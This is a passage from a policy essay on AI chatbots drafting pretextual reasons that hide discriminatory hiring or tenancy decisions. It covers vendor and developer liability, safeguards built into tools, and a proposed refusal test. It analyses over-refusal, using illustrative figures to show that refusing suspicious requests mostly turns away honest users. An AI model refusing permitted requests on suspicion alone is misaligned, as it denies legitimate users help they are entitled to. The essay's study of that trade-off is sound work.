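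Tamkin and colleagues found that telling Claude 2.0 that discrimination was illegal, or asking it to think about how to avoid discriminating, removed most of the differences in how it treated demographic groups. They nevertheless wrote that Anthropic did not permit automated decisions in the high-risk cases they had studied. Their caution looks justified, since Karvonen and Marks later found that similar instructions could fail when a prompt included realistic details about an employer.

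A test of cover reasons would not be hard to build. Researchers could write matched requests in which the user states a discriminatory motive, gives no motive or supplies notes, and swap the group that the user wants to exclude. They would need to count a neutral letter written after a stated discriminatory motive as a failure, even if it contains no offensive words. They would also need honest requests as a control, because otherwise a model that refused every request would get a perfect score. They would need about 200 requests per group to reliably detect a difference between an 80% refusal rate for one group and a 90% rate for another.

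### Liability for vendors of decision tools

In the United States, the legal risk so far falls mainly on vendors whose tools help choose people. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's hiring software, and every one turned him down. When he sued Workday in 2023, the company argued that it was not his prospective employer and that its customers made the decisions.

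The main federal laws on job discrimination define an employer to include its *agents*, people or companies to whom it delegates some of its functions. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco held that Workday could count as an agent if, as Mobley alleged, its software recommended some candidates and rejected others. She contrasted this with software that mechanically applies criteria set by the employer. She let Mobley's disparate impact claims continue but dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination, because he had not alleged facts showing that Workday meant to discriminate. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim.

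Neither ruling decided whether Workday's tools discriminate. The agent theory also fits screening tools better than tools that only write letters. When a manager makes the decision and the software then drafts the refusal, the vendor has not taken over the employer's job of choosing.

A housing case has gone further, though only to a settlement. Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts with a housing voucher, applied for a flat, and the management company rejected her after a low score from SafeRent, a tenant-screening company. When she tried to appeal, the management company told her it could not override the result. She and another applicant alleged that the score disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants by giving too much weight to credit history and not accounting for vouchers, which guarantee much of the rent. SafeRent replied that landlords made the decisions. A federal judge let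 the main housing discrimination claims proceed in 2023.

SafeRent settled for about $2.3 million without admitting fault, and a judge approved the deal in November 2024. For five years, the company may not score applicants who use vouchers unless independent experts have validated the scoring. The management company had treated the score as a sufficient reason, so Louis learned very little about what had counted against her. Applicants learn similarly little when a vendor supplies both a verdict and a neutral explanation for it.

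### Liability for developers of general models

The developer of a general chatbot is less involved in the decision. It usually doesn't know that a landlord is choosing tenants, has no access to the other applicants' files, and sells the same service for many unrelated uses. Suing it as the landlord's agent would be difficult, because the landlord hasn't delegated the choice of tenant to it.

State laws on *aiding and abetting* fit requested cover better, because they apply to people who help someone else discriminate. New York forbids anyone to "aid, abet, incite, compel or coerce" unlawful discrimination. In *Griffin v. Sirva* (2017), the state's highest court read this broadly, holding that it could apply to a company that did not employ the people who had lost their jobs. New Jersey has a similar law, but its supreme court requires that the helper knew of its role in the wrongdoing and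 gave substantial assistance.

The obstacle to holding a developer liable is showing that it knew about the discrimination. A chatbot may process a sentence in which a landlord admits to an unlawful motive, but no employee of the developer reads it, and it is far from clear that a company knows everything its software has processed. A claimant would have a stronger argument if the developer's monitoring had repeatedly flagged the same account and staff had done nothing. This gives developers a reason not to look for discrimination, because a developer that looks acquires knowledge that a less careful competitor avoids. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by protecting companies that act promptly on what they find.

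Developers may also invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, the federal law that protects online services from liability for information that someone else provides. The law does not protect a company that is responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a federal appeals court held that a website lost its protection when it made users answer questions about their sex, sexual orientation and children, but kept it for an open text box where users could write whatever they liked.

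When a landlord asks a chatbot for reasons and it writes three paragraphs about an applicant's finances, the chatbot seems to be helping write the content, not just providing a blank text box. The developer has a better argument for Section 230 protection when the landlord supplies the reason and the chatbot only corrects the grammar. OpenAI drew roughly this line between polishing a user's text and adding to it. The Supreme Court has not decided how Section 230 applies to text that a model writes. Even without that protection, a claimant would have to show that the developer had broken some law.

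A deployer can also take on a vendor's duties. Under the EU's AI Act, anyone who changes the purpose of a general system so that it becomes high-risk counts as its provider. An employer that sets up an ordinary chatbot to rank applicants could therefore become responsible for testing and documenting it once the Act's postponed rules apply. In Colorado, a usage policy that allows such decisions with human review may not be strict enough to qualify for the exemption for general-purpose chatbots.

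### Tools that make pretexts harder to write

Vendors of hiring or rental tools can build in safeguards that chatbot developers can't, because these tools hold every applicant's file and record when each step happened.

The most useful safeguard is probably to make decision-makers record their reasons before the tool lets them reject anyone. If a manager has to enter "insufficient software experience" before making an offer, that reason cannot have come from a chatbot's draft a week later. Recording the criteria before anyone opens the files would also make it harder to change the standards later. A manager can still decide privately in the first ten seconds and then fill in the form, and the timestamp would not show that the decision came before the reason. Honest managers sometimes realise only later why a candidate seemed wrong, so a good tool would let them add a dated note without overwriting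 the original.

The tool can also tie each reason to data in the file. Instead of accepting "unstable income", it could require the landlord to select the income records and state a threshold. This would stop most false reasons, including any a language model invents, but not true reasons that played no part in the decision. Once the reason is stated as a rule, the tool can automatically run the consistency test and count the accepted tenants who failed the same rule.

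A landlord who sees that comparison before committing to a reason can try one weakness after another until they find one that none of the accepted tenants share, which would turn the safeguard into a tool for fairwashing. To prevent this, the tool could make the landlord commit to a reason before it runs the comparison, record any reasons they withdraw, and send the results to someone other than the decision-maker. A landlord with one flat has no such colleague, so this last step works better for large employers and letting agents.

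Both measures depend on logs. A useful log would include the file as it stood at the time, the prompts and drafts, the model's version and any changes the user made, because an investigator can't rerun a decision without them. The AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically, and providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. That minimum is far shorter than the one California sets for hiring data.

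The realistic measures for a general chatbot are more modest. It can ask for the actual reason, avoid adding facts the user hasn't supplied, and label anything it inferred from a file as its own suggestion. A manager who pastes the draft into a memo will then at least have to delete the label to hide that the reason came from a chatbot.

### Surveillance, over-refusal and developers as judges

Some people will object that these measures use a writing aid to report on its users. The objection is strong against routine monitoring of general chatbots, because developers would have to scan private conversations for discriminatory motives. They would flag many people who write about discrimination for good reasons, including applicants describing what happened to them and lawyers preparing their cases. The objection is much weaker against logs in hiring tools, because employers already have to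 keep hiring records and the log can stay with the employer until a court or regulator asks for it. A model can also respond to what a user has just typed without a surveillance system.

Over-refusal is a more practical worry. Suppose 1,000 users each ask a model for reasons to support a decision they have already made, and 50 of them are hiding discrimination. A model that refuses suspicious requests might turn away 30 of those 50, along with 10% of the honest users. That makes 95 honest users and 30 dishonest ones, so about three-quarters of the refusals are mistakes. These figures are invented, but when so many users are honest, even a fairly accurate filter produces mostly false alarms. If the model asks a question instead, those 95 users lose half a minute each. That is a good reason to refuse outright only when the user has stated a discriminatory motive.

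OpenAI raises the concern about judging in *Our approach to the Model Spec*, where it writes that if it trained models to obey only instructions it considered good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The concern is stronger with discrimination law, because the law varies between countries and has exceptions that reasonable people dispute. A developer that tried to decide which preferences were lawful would sometimes be wrong, as the advertisement excluding parents suggests.

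A narrower rule avoids most of this. A model can decline to present a reason for a decision when the user has said it was not the reason. Applying this rule doesn't require deciding whether the women's refuge qualifies for an exception or whether a roommate falls under the Fair Housing Act. The rule would apply equally to a landlord who wanted to exclude white applicants and one who wanted to exclude Black applicants. It does require a judgment that people should not deceive others about why they refused them, and some users will resent even that. For instance, an employer may want to spare a candidate's feelings by blaming the budget. The model could offer that employer a kind letter that gives no reason.
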